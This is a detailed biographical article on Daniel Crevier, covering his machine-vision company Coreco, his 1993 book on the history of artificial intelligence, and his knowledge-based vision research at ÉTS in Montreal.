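# Daniel Crevier: engineer, computer vision researcher and historian of artificial intelligence

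## From an MIT doctorate to founding and selling Coreco

Daniel Crevier (born 1947) is a Canadian engineer who built a business in machine vision, the use of cameras and computers to inspect, measure or recognise things, mostly in industry and medicine. He took a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1974. In 1979 he founded Coreco, a Quebec company that later made circuit boards that transfer camera images to computers. He was its president in 1987. In 1993 he published a history of artificial intelligence, and in the mid-1990s he did research at the École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS), an engineering school in Montreal. By 2000 another executive was running Coreco, and in 2005 Dalsa, an Ontario maker of image sensors and cameras, bought the company.

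Yan Barcelo, who wrote about Coreco in the Quebec business weekly Les Affaires (1987), mentioned that Crevier had an MIT doctorate and had earlier done research at Hydro-Québec, the provincial electricity company. *Coreco Imaging Celebrates 25 Years in Business* (2004), a company anniversary release that ran in SMT007 Magazine, describes Coreco's founder as an MIT graduate. Neither text gives a department, thesis title or supervisor, and no thesis record has been found. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Crevier, who went on to write a history of artificial intelligence, was a student in MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, which was one of the world's leading ones in 1974. He probably worked at Hydro-Québec between finishing his doctorate and founding Coreco, though Barcelo gave no dates.

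### From camera to decision

A machine vision system starts with a camera, which turns light into an electrical signal. In the 1980s this was usually an ordinary video signal, a voltage that rises and falls as the camera scans the scene line by line. A computer can't process this voltage directly, so a circuit board inside it, called a frame grabber, measures the voltage many times along each line and stores each measurement as a number. If each number is one byte, the values range from 0 for black to 255 for white. Each number is one pixel, and a full grid of pixels is a digital image.

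A program then has to divide the image into regions that belong together, such as the parts of one object, a step called image segmentation. Next, in the interpretation step, it works out what the regions are and what to do about them, sometimes using rules written by a human expert.

One use Crevier described in 1987 was checking bacterial cultures in a Petri dish for the pharmaceutical industry. For segmentation, a simple program could mark every pixel brighter than some threshold, join the marked pixels that touch into blobs, and count the blobs. For interpretation, it could use a single rule, such as rejecting any dish with more than fifty blobs. This would work well on a clean, evenly lit dish but go wrong when two colonies overlap or the lamp dims, because a brightness threshold contains no information about what a colony looks like. Crevier's academic research dealt with segmentation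 and interpretation, the later links of the chain. Coreco's main products belonged to the second link, the frame grabber, where the difficulty was too much data.

### Why the boards had their own memory and processors

An image 640 pixels wide and 480 high, at one byte per pixel, takes up 307,200 bytes. A North American video camera delivers about thirty such images a second, so the frame grabber produces about 9.2 megabytes per second.

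Those bytes have to cross the computer's bus, the shared wires that link its plug-in boards to its processor and memory. PCs of the mid-1980s used the bus later known as ISA. It carried two bytes at a time, ran at about 8.3 million clock cycles a second, and needed at least two cycles for each transfer. It could therefore carry at most about 8.3 megabytes a second, and real boards got less because they shared the bus with the disk and everything else. PCI, which replaced ISA during the 1990s, carried four bytes per cycle at 33 million cycles a second, or at most about 132 megabytes a second.

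| Image, at 30 a second | Megabytes a second | Compared with the ISA ceiling | Share of the PCI ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 640 × 480, one byte per pixel | 9.2 | 1.1 times | 7% |
| 640 × 480, three bytes per pixel (colour) | 27.6 | 3.3 times | 21% |
| 1024 × 1024, one byte per pixel | 31.5 | 3.8 times | 24% |

So even the smallest of these streams was too much for an ISA bus carrying no other data. A board for such a PC needed enough memory of its own to hold at least one complete image, which the computer could then read as fast as the bus allowed. The PC's main memory was also limited. Programs under DOS, the usual PC operating system, had 640 kilobytes to work in, and a single 1024 × 1024 image at one byte per pixel takes up 1,024 kilobytes.

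The processor was a worse bottleneck than the bus. At 9.2 million pixels a second, a new pixel arrived every 109 billionths of a second. One clock cycle of an 8-megahertz processor, typical of a good PC around 1986, lasted 125 billionths of a second. The processor therefore had less than one cycle per pixel, which was too little time even to copy it.

Useful operations take far more computation than copying. A common one is the 3 × 3 convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its eight neighbours. Engineers use it to smooth out noise or bring out edges. It takes nine multiplications per pixel, or about 83 million a second at video rate, and a PC processor of that period managed fewer than one million. In 1986 Matrox, a rival company in the Montreal area, introduced a board that ran 3 × 3 convolutions on 640 × 480 images in real time. Its co-founder Lorne Trottier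 had worked out how to do the arithmetic on a graphics chip, as he recounted in Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *At the interface between microprocessors and video*. With a processor on the board, only the results have to cross the bus. For the Petri dish, those might be a count and a few dozen positions, which take up a few hundred bytes instead of 307,200.

Cost was the other obstacle. Trottier recalled that before PC boards, image processing required a minicomputer that "cost a fortune", and in the 1970s Matrox paid $600 for each chip that digitized video. As those chips became cheaper and PCs spread, a small company could sell to laboratories and factories that already had PCs and needed only a board and a camera.

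### From contract research to the Oculus boards

Crevier set up Coreco in 1979 to do contract research, and its name is a contraction of "COntractual REsearch COmpany", according to the anniversary release in SMT007 Magazine. The company incorporated in the mid-1980s and began to sell its hardware commercially. Barcelo wrote in Les Affaires that the company was born in 1983 and made its first sales in 1984. But Les Affaires also described Coreco as a small consulting firm that had turned sharply towards production, so 1983 is probably when the product business, or the corporation behind it, took shape.

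Crevier and his colleagues chose machine vision on the basis of market studies. A Chicago research firm had predicted growth of 40 to 50 percent a year, with the industrial market in the United States alone growing from $50 million in 1983 to $1 billion in 1990. By 1987 actual growth was nearer 30 percent, a rate at which $50 million becomes only about $314 million after seven years. Crevier still expected the market to reach $1 billion, because he thought scientific users, whom the forecast had left out, would make up the difference. He was defending the forecast, but he was also counting a broader market than it had covered. He was right, though, that there was a market, and Coreco was still selling into it eighteen years later.

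His product that summer was the Oculus-400 (*oculus* is Latin for eye), a board that Coreco unveiled on July 8, 1987. It captured monochrome images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, or colour images of 640 × 480 or 512 × 512. It could show motion on the computer's screen as the camera filmed it, and it accepted up to four cameras at once. Because the board turned the picture into a grid of numbers, a program could calculate an object's surface area or speed. Crevier told the press conference that no other company offered a product with these characteristics. That may have been true of the exact combination, but Matrox had sold frame grabbers for the PC since the early 1980s and had released its convolution board the year before.

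Crevier said General Motors used this kind of equipment to inspect the contours of moulds for plastic parts. Preco Industries, a Kansas toolmaker, guided an industrial press with a camera and an earlier Coreco board, and expected finer control from the new one. The board cost between $8,000 and $12,000, while a complete industrial installation, by the newspaper's figures, ran from $25,000 to $550,000. Crevier said Coreco had more orders than it could fill and hoped for several million dollars' worth in the next six to twelve months. Most of all, he wanted a large computer manufacturer to put the board in its catalogue.

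### Paying for the research

These were big hopes for a company that expected sales of about $1 million that year. It had 25 employees, 12 of them in research. Since it started, it had spent more than $1.5 million on research and development, which its sales could not have covered. Over $600,000 of that went to the Oculus-400.

Bernard Brault, Coreco's vice-president for finance, told Barcelo that government grants and refundable tax credits had paid for about 75 percent of the company's operating budget in 1985. The government pays a refundable credit in cash even to a company that owes no tax, such as a young firm without profits. The federal credit was worth 35 percent of eligible research spending, and Quebec had recently added 20 percent. Coreco also used a Quebec programme that paid 70 percent of a newly hired researcher's salary in the first year and 30 percent in the second. It had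 a grant from the National Research Council of Canada and a loan from a provincial agency, AQVIR, which it was to repay through a royalty on sales.

Quebec paid its tax credits within three or four months, but the federal government was slower and disputed the amounts. It offered $25,000 on a claim of $75,000, which Coreco contested, and claims filed in 1985 were still unpaid in the summer of 1987. Crevier complained that federal officials interpreted the law narrowly and cut whatever they could. By then public money covered only about a quarter of the research budget, partly because the company had grown and partly because changes to the tax rules had made anything close to the earlier 75 percent impossible.

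Coreco made its largest concession to Altamira, a venture capital firm in Dorval, near Montreal, which took 47 percent of the voting shares and a block of non-voting shares. Crevier thought the deal was worthwhile. He said that government departments that had been talking to Coreco without committing released their money once Altamira had invested, and the firm also brought contacts and a sharper sense of marketing. But the deal left the founder's side close to losing its majority only three years after the first sales.

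Some of Crevier's few published remarks about how he worked concern managing this work. He said research had never been a mystery to him, since it was a matter of setting objectives and forecasting costs, but he admitted that Coreco's projects always cost twice as much and took twice as long as planned. He believed a manager had to hold researchers to their objectives but leave them some freedom, because a project could be maturing even when a researcher produced nothing visible for a month. He recommended that companies new to research undertake a joint project with a university, but warned that academics are independent and don't always feel the pressure of a company's deadlines.

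### From the ISA bus to PCI

Coreco was still using the Oculus name in 1994, the date of a frame grabber now held by the Computer History Museum in California. It consists of two circuit boards for the ISA bus. By the end of 1998, Coreco was best known for frame grabbers, image processors and display controllers for faster buses, namely PCI and two that were common in industrial computers, VME and CompactPCI, according to Vision Systems Design's *PCI-based image compression* (1998). The company also sold an add-on module that compressed images on the board, with or without loss of detail. Compression was another way to handle the data rate, for customers who wanted to archive long video sequences.

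PCI began to weaken the case for doing everything on the board. If a 640 × 480 stream takes up only 7 percent of the bus, the simplest design is to send the whole image to the PC's memory and let the PC's processor, by then hundreds of times faster than in 1986, analyze it. Some of Coreco's later products followed this pattern. The PC2-Vision board, announced in ThomasNet's *Analog frame grabber interfaces with variety of cameras*, had circuitry to write images straight into the computer's memory with very little work for the processor. The PC2-CamLink did a similar job for one digital camera over a 32-bit PCI bus, and ThomasNet's *Image Acquisition Board targets machine vision applications* (2004) shows that Coreco aimed it at cost-conscious buyers.

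Coreco could then sell the analysis separately. Its Sapera Processing software, described in ThomasNet's *Software include key functions for blob analysis and OCR*, measured blobs like those in the Petri dish and read printed characters, including badly degraded ones, for inspection lines in the drug and electronics industries. It used special instructions in the PC's own processor for speed and did not depend on any particular frame grabber. Coreco had earned its income from the second link of the chain, and now it was selling the third and part of the fourth. It still offered vision processors alongside the plainer boards.

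### Going public and buying other companies

In April 1996 Coreco filed a prospectus for its first public share offering, managed by the brokerage Richardson Greenshields. The notice in Les Affaires (1996) mentioned a secondary placement, meaning that existing shareholders were selling some of their own shares alongside the new ones. It did not name the sellers, so it is unknown whether Crevier or Altamira sold any shares.

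Coreco soon began acquiring other companies, buying Logical Vision of Vancouver in 1997 and Dipix of Ottawa in 1999. Its largest purchase with an available price was Imaging Technology Incorporated of Bedford, Massachusetts, which made vision hardware and software for inspection, medical testing and defence. Coreco announced the deal on June 16, 2000, in a release preserved by A3, *Coreco to Acquire Imaging Technology Incorporated* (2000). It planned to pay the British owner, Fairey Group, about US$14.5 million in cash and complete the purchase on June 30. Coreco's anniversary release four years later dated the purchase to 2001. The 2000 release is the better source for when the parties made the deal, but it gave only a planned closing date, and the closing may have been delayed into 2001.

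According to the 2000 release, Imaging Technology had sales of about US$15 million in 1999, and Coreco's management expected the purchase to more than double annual revenues. Coreco's own sales must therefore have been somewhat below US$15 million, compared with the roughly C$1 million it had expected in 1987. Management put the overlap between the two product lines at no more than 5 percent, so Coreco was mainly paying for new products and a sales network in the United States. In 2002 it set up a division in Billerica, Massachusetts, to sell to factories as well as to the firms that build vision systems for them.

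Keith Reuben spoke for Coreco in 2000 as its president and chief executive, so Crevier must have given up the presidency between August 1987 and June 2000. His book and his work at ÉTS fall within those years, and he may have handed over the daily running of the company to make time for them, but no source gives the date or the reason.

### The sale to Dalsa

On February 17, 2005, Dalsa announced that it would buy Coreco for about $72 million. It offered 0.5207 of a Dalsa share, $10 in cash, or a combination of the two for each Coreco share, with total cash limited to $35 million. The trade-press report *Dalsa to Acquire Coreco* (2005) doesn't specify which dollars, but they are probably Canadian, since both companies were Canadian and the announcement came from Waterloo, Ontario.

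At $10 each, $72 million corresponds to about 7.2 million Coreco shares. The cash limit would have covered 3.5 million of them, just under half, so Coreco's shareholders as a group had to take at least half their payment in Dalsa stock. The exchange ratio implies a value of about $19.20 per Dalsa share.

Crevier appears in the announcement as Coreco's founder, with no executive title. He and the chairman, Robert Mee, agreed in advance to tender a combined 11 percent of Coreco's shares, worth about $8 million on the figures above. The split between them is not public. Both boards supported the deal unanimously, but it still needed two-thirds of the votes cast by Coreco's shareholders.

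The deal was meant to combine Dalsa's sensors and cameras with Coreco's products for the next stages of machine vision. Reuben, who was to stay on as president of the combined Dalsa Coreco business, said that Coreco had long wanted access to sensor technology, partly for smart cameras, which put the camera and the processing in a single housing. In the short term, both companies saw a market in inspecting flat-panel displays, where each was already strong. The American technology group Teledyne later bought Dalsa, which became Teledyne DALSA.

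Crevier was also associated with another company, about which almost nothing is on record. A paper he published in 1999 lists his address as Ophthalmos Systems in Longueuil, the Montreal suburb where Coreco had its offices in 1987. *Ophthalmos* is Greek for eye, as *oculus* is Latin, so a vision business is a fair guess, but what the firm did and what position he held there remain unknown. The website of the Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes research into preserving brains after death, has an entry titled *Daniel Crevier* that describes him as an author and the founder of Coreco.

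## How Crevier wrote his 1993 history of AI

In April 1993 the New York publisher Basic Books released Crevier's *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence*, a 386-page history for general readers. He kept his ties to his company while writing it. The ACM Digital Library, a database of computing publications, lists both Coreco and ÉTS as his affiliations in its record of the book.

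The library catalogue WorldCat describes Crevier's book as part intellectual history and part business history, with many anecdotes about the field's founders and their feuds. The founding event is a meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956, where ten young scientists discussed whether a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence and predicted that they would live to see it done. By the early 1990s the successes included robots, strong chess programs and expert systems, which reach conclusions by applying rules drawn from human expertise. Language processing and learning were among the failures. Crevier also covered newer projects such as Soar, a general problem-solving program he later used in his own research, and Cyc, an attempt to write down common knowledge by hand.

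### Why an engineer wrote it

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes two recollections that help explain Crevier's interest. In the preface, Crevier wrote that the AI experiments of the 1960s and early 1970s were "fun to watch", but that their techniques soon proved useless outside carefully simplified problems. SHRDLU, a famous example from MIT, followed typed English instructions about simulated toy blocks on a table but could not handle any other subject. Crevier finished his doctorate at MIT in 1974, so he may have watched some of these experiments in person.

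Crevier also recalled reading in the early 1980s about expert systems as the next breakthrough. He thought broad artificial intelligence might still be many years off, but a program that captured an expert's decisions on one narrow task suddenly seemed within reach. He soon had a business interest in AI as well, through Coreco, which made its first sales in 1984. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, by the estimate of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which counted makers of vision systems as part of the industry.

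Crevier was probably working on the book by 1991. Its Library of Congress number, 91055461, begins with the year in which the library assigned it. Publishers could request a number before a book came out, so Basic Books had probably accepted the project by that year. Crevier must have interviewed Allen Newell before Newell died in July 1992.

### What the interviews gave him

Crevier based the book on long interviews with researchers including Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston of MIT, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had been a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s and later moved to Carnegie Mellon. These six had made their careers at the three richest American AI laboratories, which affected what they remembered.

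Moravec supplied one of the book's most repeated stories. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for much of American AI in the 1960s and cut its support in the mid-1970s. Moravec told Crevier that researchers had brought this on themselves. He said that after promising too much in one proposal, they felt they couldn't promise less in the next, so they promised more. According to Moravec, people at DARPA talked of punishing some researchers by taking away nearly all the money from contracts worth $2 million a year.

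Moravec's account is vivid and its mechanism is plausible, but he was a student at the time and was reporting what other people had said. Ron Ohlander, a DARPA official, gave a different account at a 1984 panel discussion. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript. When someone in the audience asked why DARPA had cut its speech-understanding research in the 1970s, Ohlander said the programme had been dropped for political reasons, to make way for newer projects, and that most of the agency's AI work had survived. He hadn't been there either. The Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed in 1969, had also pushed military research money towards practical missions. Irritation at broken promises was probably one of several causes of the cuts, and Crevier's interview is a good record of that irritation.

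Interviews could also reveal things the founders had little reason to publish. On page 258, which historians still cite, Newell admits that he and Simon had kept the aims of early AI vague, blurring the distinction between scientists studying the mind and engineers building useful tools.

### Minsky and the *Life* article

In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. People still cite it to show how wild the early forecasts were.

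Crevier reported on page 96 that Minsky vehemently denied saying it and issued a letter denouncing the article. Darrach had also written that Shakey, with the right equipment, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth. Crevier commented that the robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

Muehlhauser went back to the original article and found good reasons to distrust it. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that the team was changing computers during Darrach's visits and never gave him a demonstration. So Crevier was right to report the denial, and the three-to-eight-year figure is probably unreliable. Minsky was still an optimist, though. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He later said that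 he had shared John McCarthy's view that success might take from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that view before 1981.

### The 1984 panel and the "AI winter"

Page 203 of Crevier's book is the usual reference for the origin of the phrase "AI winter", meaning a collapse of funding and interest after a period of hype. In the familiar version, two veterans warned the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) that pessimism among AI researchers would spread to the press, leading funders to make severe cuts and ending serious research. The encyclopedia article *AI winter*, as archived in 2014, named the two as Roger Schank and Minsky. Later retellings replace Minsky with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon.

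The transcript supports little of this beyond the date and the phrase. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the panel, introduced the term and credited it to "some", so he wasn't claiming to have invented it. In his worst case, the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles would not work, Japan would abandon its national computing project, and every start-up would go under. Researchers would then be unable to get money for anything connected with AI and would hurriedly rename their projects. He thought even a milder version was unlikely.

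Minsky was not on the panel. Schank did give a warning, but he called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He was worried about large companies, which were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had barely studied the subject. He expected the companies' presidents to complain to officials near the top of the Defense Department when those groups disappointed them. John McDermott argued almost the opposite of what the retellings attribute to him. He considered four kinds of false expectation and doubted that any of them would make funders withdraw. For example, a customer who had believed that an expert system never made mistakes would simply learn that it did.

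*AI Magazine* had printed the transcript in the fall of 1985, so Crevier could have checked the story against it. But the retellings cite his page without quoting it, so later writers may have introduced the errors. Either way, McDermott and colleagues' transcript is the better source for who said what in 1984.

The downturn came anyway, but none of the panelists had described the cause of its first big failure. Lisp machines were expensive computers built to run AI researchers' favourite programming language, and the market for them collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could now run it nearly as well.

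The transcript does support Crevier's broader claim on page 144 that older researchers realized during the 1970s that their schedules had been far too optimistic, and that some of them cautioned younger colleagues when money returned in the 1980s. Schank gave such a warning, recalling that a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years, and he admitted to the audience that he hadn't.

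### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Crevier describes the 1970s as a disappointing decade for AI. By its end the field was "older and wiser", he wrote on page 196, but in practical terms the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had ten years before. Muehlhauser found broad agreement among the histories he read that most researchers had become more careful by the early to mid 1970s. This is consistent with a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, in which only 27 percent expected human-level machines within twenty years and 42 percent thought they would take more than fifty. No earlier survey exists, though, so the figures can't show how far opinion had moved.

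The field itself may not have shrunk. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote his own history in 2009, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The historian Thomas Haigh went further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), arguing that the AI community grew steadily through the supposed winter. According to a set of his lecture slides, membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the main American computing society, nearly tripled from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, the years that people usually describe as the coldest.

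Membership is an imperfect measure, since joining a society is much easier than running a laboratory. But Haigh's explanation for the winter story applies to Crevier's method. In its summary of a podcast interview with Haigh, the technology podcast network TWiT says the idea of a deep freeze came mainly from insiders at a few privileged laboratories that had lost easy government money. It names MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, where Crevier's known interviewees had worked. If he had interviewed people who entered AI at smaller universities in the 1970s, he might have heard about a field that was opening up.

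Even at MIT, people remembered the 1970s differently. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that the AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he visited in 1974. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder. Crevier's account is therefore a poor guide to the size of the field, though it is a good guide to how expectations of general intelligence fell.

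### Crevier and McCorduck

Before Crevier, the American writer Pamela McCorduck had also used interviews with the founders to write a history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979). Most later authors followed her outline, which ran from a long prehistory of automata to Dartmouth and then to progress with interruptions. She had close ties to Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists, and her book tended to favour Simon's view of events.

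One of McCorduck's interviews shows how much an author's selection can affect a history. J. C. Shaw, who wrote the pioneering Logic Theorist program with Newell and Simon, told her in 1975 that he had seen AI as a way past the limits of operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. His account would make AI partly a response to practical problems of management and defence. McCorduck left it out because she preferred to describe AI as an ancient dream of building minds.

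Crevier benefited from writing later than McCorduck, who in 1979 could report almost no transfer of AI from the laboratory to business. By 1993 Crevier could describe an AI industry that had boomed and partly collapsed, and he had run a company in a closely related field.

The two also differ over Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who wrote a scathing report on AI in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute. Muehlhauser got the impression from McCorduck's chapter that Dreyfus had argued badly and that researchers were right to ignore him. Crevier thought Dreyfus had been right on many points, though he overstated some and his tone didn't help. Muehlhauser then read the 1965 report and strongly agreed with Crevier. Crevier's favourable account of Dreyfus is probably the best evidence that he did more than repeat what the founders told him, since many of them detested Dreyfus.

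Garvey (2018), then a doctoral candidate in science and technology studies, cited both books as examples of AI history by insiders and developers, most often from a narrowly American perspective. Crevier's known interviewees did all work in the United States, but the description of insiders and developers fits him only loosely, because he was an engineer running a company in Quebec and belonged to none of the laboratories he wrote about.

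McCorduck revised *Machines Who Think* for a second edition in 2004, adding an afterword and a new timeline. Crevier's history stops in the early 1990s.

### Reviews and editions

The book attracted attention well beyond computing. Igor Aleksander, a British neural-network researcher, reviewed it in *Nature* in July 1993 ("Ambitious intentions"), and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge reviewed it in *Science* that August ("Grand Hopes"). Ulrich Eisenecker wrote about it for *AI Communications*, Janet Vaux for *New Scientist* and Charles Fair for the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*. *Wired* also covered it. The last of these academic reviews, McKevitt's *Daniel Crevier, AI* (1997), appeared in the *British Journal for the History of Science*.

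*AI*, a review in the American book trade magazine Publishers Weekly, credited Crevier with documenting the field's "jolts and starts" and with drawing on Minsky, Simon and Newell, but complained of too many acronyms. It compared the book to a sermon preached to believers and expected it to appeal mostly to AI's followers. The complaint about acronyms is plausible, since the book covers SOAR, Cyc and EURISKO. The charge of preaching may fit Crevier's predictions better than his history, since he mocked Shakey's driving, defended much of Dreyfus's case and wrote that ten years of work had brought the intelligent machine no closer.

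Open Library has four entries for the book, all in English. One, titled *AI* and dated 1992, has the same ISBN as another dated April 1993, so the two are almost certainly the same hardback. The other two are a 1993 paperback and a 1993 edition under the imprint's one-word spelling, BasicBooks. The catalogues list no translation or revised edition. By May 2016 the ACM Digital Library listed 16 citations of the book, which is low for a standard reference, though the database's coverage outside computing is limited.

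### Common sense by 2020

According to Publishers Weekly, Crevier predicted that computers would be able to reason with common sense by about 2020. WorldCat's vaguer summary mentions researchers who hoped to teach computers common sense early in the 21st century, and calls this "the next necessary breakthrough". Common sense here means the everyday knowledge that people rarely state, such as the fact that a cup of coffee spills if you tip it. The programs of 1993 lacked it, so an expert system could give sound advice on one narrow subject and absurd advice just outside it.

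His date was close. In a test that researchers proposed in 2012, a computer reads a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and has to say what "it" refers to. Grammar doesn't settle the question, but everyday knowledge of packing does. By 2019 the best language models got about nine in ten of these right, and by 2025 and 2026 general-purpose models were routinely making such inferences in ordinary conversation, with occasional odd mistakes. They had learned the necessary knowledge from enormous amounts of text. In 1993 the most ambitious effort to give computers this knowledge was Cyc, whose staff typed it in as rules. The book's list of failures at the time had two areas, learning and language.

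Crevier also considered machines that would become more intelligent than people. Publishers Weekly thought that he played down how disorienting this would be.

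## Giving vision programs knowledge: research at ÉTS, 1993 to 1997

At ÉTS, Crevier belonged to the electrical engineering department and its laboratory for imaging, vision and artificial intelligence. His job title and the dates of his appointment are unknown, but his publications from the school date from 1993 to 1997. ÉTS's *Liste des publications de "Crevier, Daniel"* has 22 entries, which cover his history of AI, seven talks and thirteen papers, eleven of them in conference proceedings. One conference paper is listed twice, under its French and English titles.

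Richard Lepage, a laboratory colleague who worked on neural networks, shares 13 of the 22 entries with Crevier. Abdenour Bouzouane shares five and Hoi J. Yoo four. The laboratory had eight researchers in 1996, according to Lepage and Noumeir in *Les techniques d'intelligence artificielle appliquées aux technologies de l'information*, the proceedings of a Montreal colloquium held that May. Much of Crevier's work with Lepage, Bouzouane and Yoo concerned how to put a vision engineer's know-how into a program.

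### Know-how that stayed in the engineer's head

In the early 1990s, engineers, including the customers who bought Coreco's boards, built each vision application largely by trial and error. They chose a filter, a threshold and a way of grouping pixels, tried them on sample images, and adjusted the settings until the results looked right. The finished program contained the settings but not the reasons for them, so someone had to work out again which ones to alter if the factory changed its lamps, and each new project started nearly from scratch.

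As a remedy, Crevier and Lepage wanted a vision tool comparable to an expert system shell, which is an expert system without the rules. A shell supplies the software that does the reasoning, and its users write rules about their own subject. With the vision tool, engineers would state what they knew, and the software would work out which operations to run.

Crevier started with programs that advise designers of vision systems. In September 1993 he presented a 13-page survey, *Expert-systems as design aids for artificial vision systems*, at an optical engineering conference in Boston. Canon had built such a program five years earlier. *A Knowledge-based Approach to Vision Algorithm Design for Industrial Parts Feeder* (Sato, Kitamura and Tamura, 1988) described a system that took sample images and a goal, questioned the user, and generated a runnable program to determine how mechanical parts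 were lying on a conveyor belt. Another expert system, described in *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)*, helped users choose lighting and optics, because neglecting these had caused many vision systems to fail.

Crevier also taught this know-how to students. *Educational experiments in machine vision* (Crevier, 1996) describes four student exercises using cheap hardware that was still good enough for real factory work. The students counted the money in a picture of coins, found the straight edges of a cube, recovered the cube's depth from a left and a right image, and converted colour images into hue, saturation and intensity.

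### The 1997 survey

Crevier and Lepage's *Knowledge-based image understanding systems: a survey* (1997) is the main product of these years. The 25-page paper appeared in the journal *Computer Vision and Image Understanding*, and VisionBib's bibliography *Knowledge-Based Vision, Surveys, Overviews* lists it alongside earlier surveys going back to the 1960s. By ÉTS's count, it had 133 citations in Scopus by December 2025, while no other paper on the school's list had more than four.

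Image understanding means working out what a scene contains, beyond finding its lines and regions. Crevier and Lepage divided the knowledge this requires into seven modules, ranging from the task domain to the use of software. They discussed separately how programs represent and use that knowledge.

A hypothetical job, finding scratches on a machined metal part, illustrates the reason to separate the modules. Only the two ends of the example, the task domain and the software, use the survey's labels. The steps between them show how many kinds of knowledge a small job needs.

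The factory's own knowledge comes first. Suppose it rejects any part with a scratch longer than 2 millimetres but accepts the fine parallel marks that the cutting tool leaves. Knowledge about light comes next. A lamp at a low angle makes a scratch look bright against a dark surface. Knowledge about the camera is then needed to convert millimetres into pixels. If 640 pixels cover 64 millimetres of metal, each pixel covers 0.1 millimetre, so the 2-millimetre limit equals 20 pixels.

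The engineer also knows that a scratch appears in the image as a thin bright line at an angle to the tool marks, and he knows which operation brings out such lines. He knows that glare can make one scratch appear as three pieces, so the program should join pieces that lie along the same line before it measures them. He knows what to do when a result looks wrong. For example, if the program finds four hundred scratches on one part, the threshold is probably too low. He also knows which software routine does the filtering, what settings it accepts, and what form its output takes.

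A conventional program mixes all of this together in a few pages of code that include an unexplained 20. With separate modules, a factory that moves its camera closer changes only the camera knowledge, and the program recalculates the 20. A factory that buys a different image-processing library changes only the software knowledge. This is a strong practical argument for the scheme if the modules are independent, but they often aren't. For example, a different lamp may turn a scratch from bright to dark, and then the description of what to look for has to change too.

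The second heading matters because the same knowledge can take several forms. The fact that tool marks run parallel could be written as an if-then rule that discards parallel lines, or included in a stored description of a normal part, which the program compares with the image. The choice affects the order of work. A program can start from the lines it has found and try to identify them, or start from the idea of a scratch and search for evidence of one. The first approach wastes effort on irrelevant lines, while the second may mistake other lines for the expected scratch.

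### Soar with a camera

Crevier, Lepage and Yoo used Soar for their own experiments. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began this problem-solving program, and Newell also proposed it as a theory of human thought. Crevier probably learned about Soar while writing his book.

Soar represents the current situation in a working memory, as symbolic statements. Its long-term knowledge includes if-then rules. On each cycle, every rule whose conditions match the working memory fires. Some rules propose operators, which are actions the program could take next, and others express preferences among them. A fixed decision procedure then picks one operator, and further rules carry it out. The encyclopedia article *Soar (cognitive architecture)* compares this level of processing to fast, skilled human behaviour.

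Sometimes the rules don't determine which operation to apply. In the scratch example, they might propose both a line filter and a simple threshold, with no preference between the two. Soar treats this as an impasse. It opens a substate, a temporary workspace for resolving the tie, and applies its usual cycle there. It might try each operation on a small patch of the image and compare the results. When the substate produces an answer, Soar traces which facts the answer depended on and stores a new rule with those facts as its conditions, a process called chunking. The next time the same facts turn up, the new rule fires and there is no impasse.

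This was an attractive idea for a vision engineer, since tuning by trial and error is a long series of impasses. A program that kept a rule from each one would accumulate the know-how that engineers usually lose. But a chunk can include only facts that were in working memory. If working memory doesn't record how bright the lamp was, Soar may learn to prefer the threshold under any lighting when it was right only under a bright lamp.

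*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) explains that most of Soar's knowledge consists of symbol structures. Its rules can't use a grid of brightness values, so something has to turn pixels into statements such as "line 17 is 20 pixels long". Soar now has a spatial-visual system between perception and working memory. In June 1993, Crevier and Lepage presented their own interface in *A visual interface for soar* at a Soar workshop in Los Angeles. *Robo-Soar* (1991) had already used a camera and a robot arm with Soar, in tasks where the program planned, took outside advice and learned from experience.

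Crevier published two more papers in 1994, this time with Yoo. The March paper reported image-processing experiments, and the December paper described an architecture for a complete image understanding system. All three papers are only four pages long, and no measured results or exact specification of the input have been found. The best clue to the input is a system that Crevier's group described in 1996. Its working memory held edge segments, which are short straight lines fitted to places where brightness changes sharply, with attributes such as length. Crevier published nothing on Soar at ÉTS after 1994. He may already have doubted the broader claims made for Soar, since he titled an invited talk in April 1994 "Soar: a unified theory of cognition?"

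### Several programs instead of one

By 1995 the group was working on a different design. In *A multi-agent model for integrated artificial vision*, Bouzouane, Lepage and Crevier (1994) proposed dividing the work of vision among agents, separate programs that each do one part and exchange results. The school's catalogue dates the paper to 1994, but they presented it at a conference in Quebec in May 1995. A week later they gave two talks on the approach in Chicoutimi, one about visual inspection.

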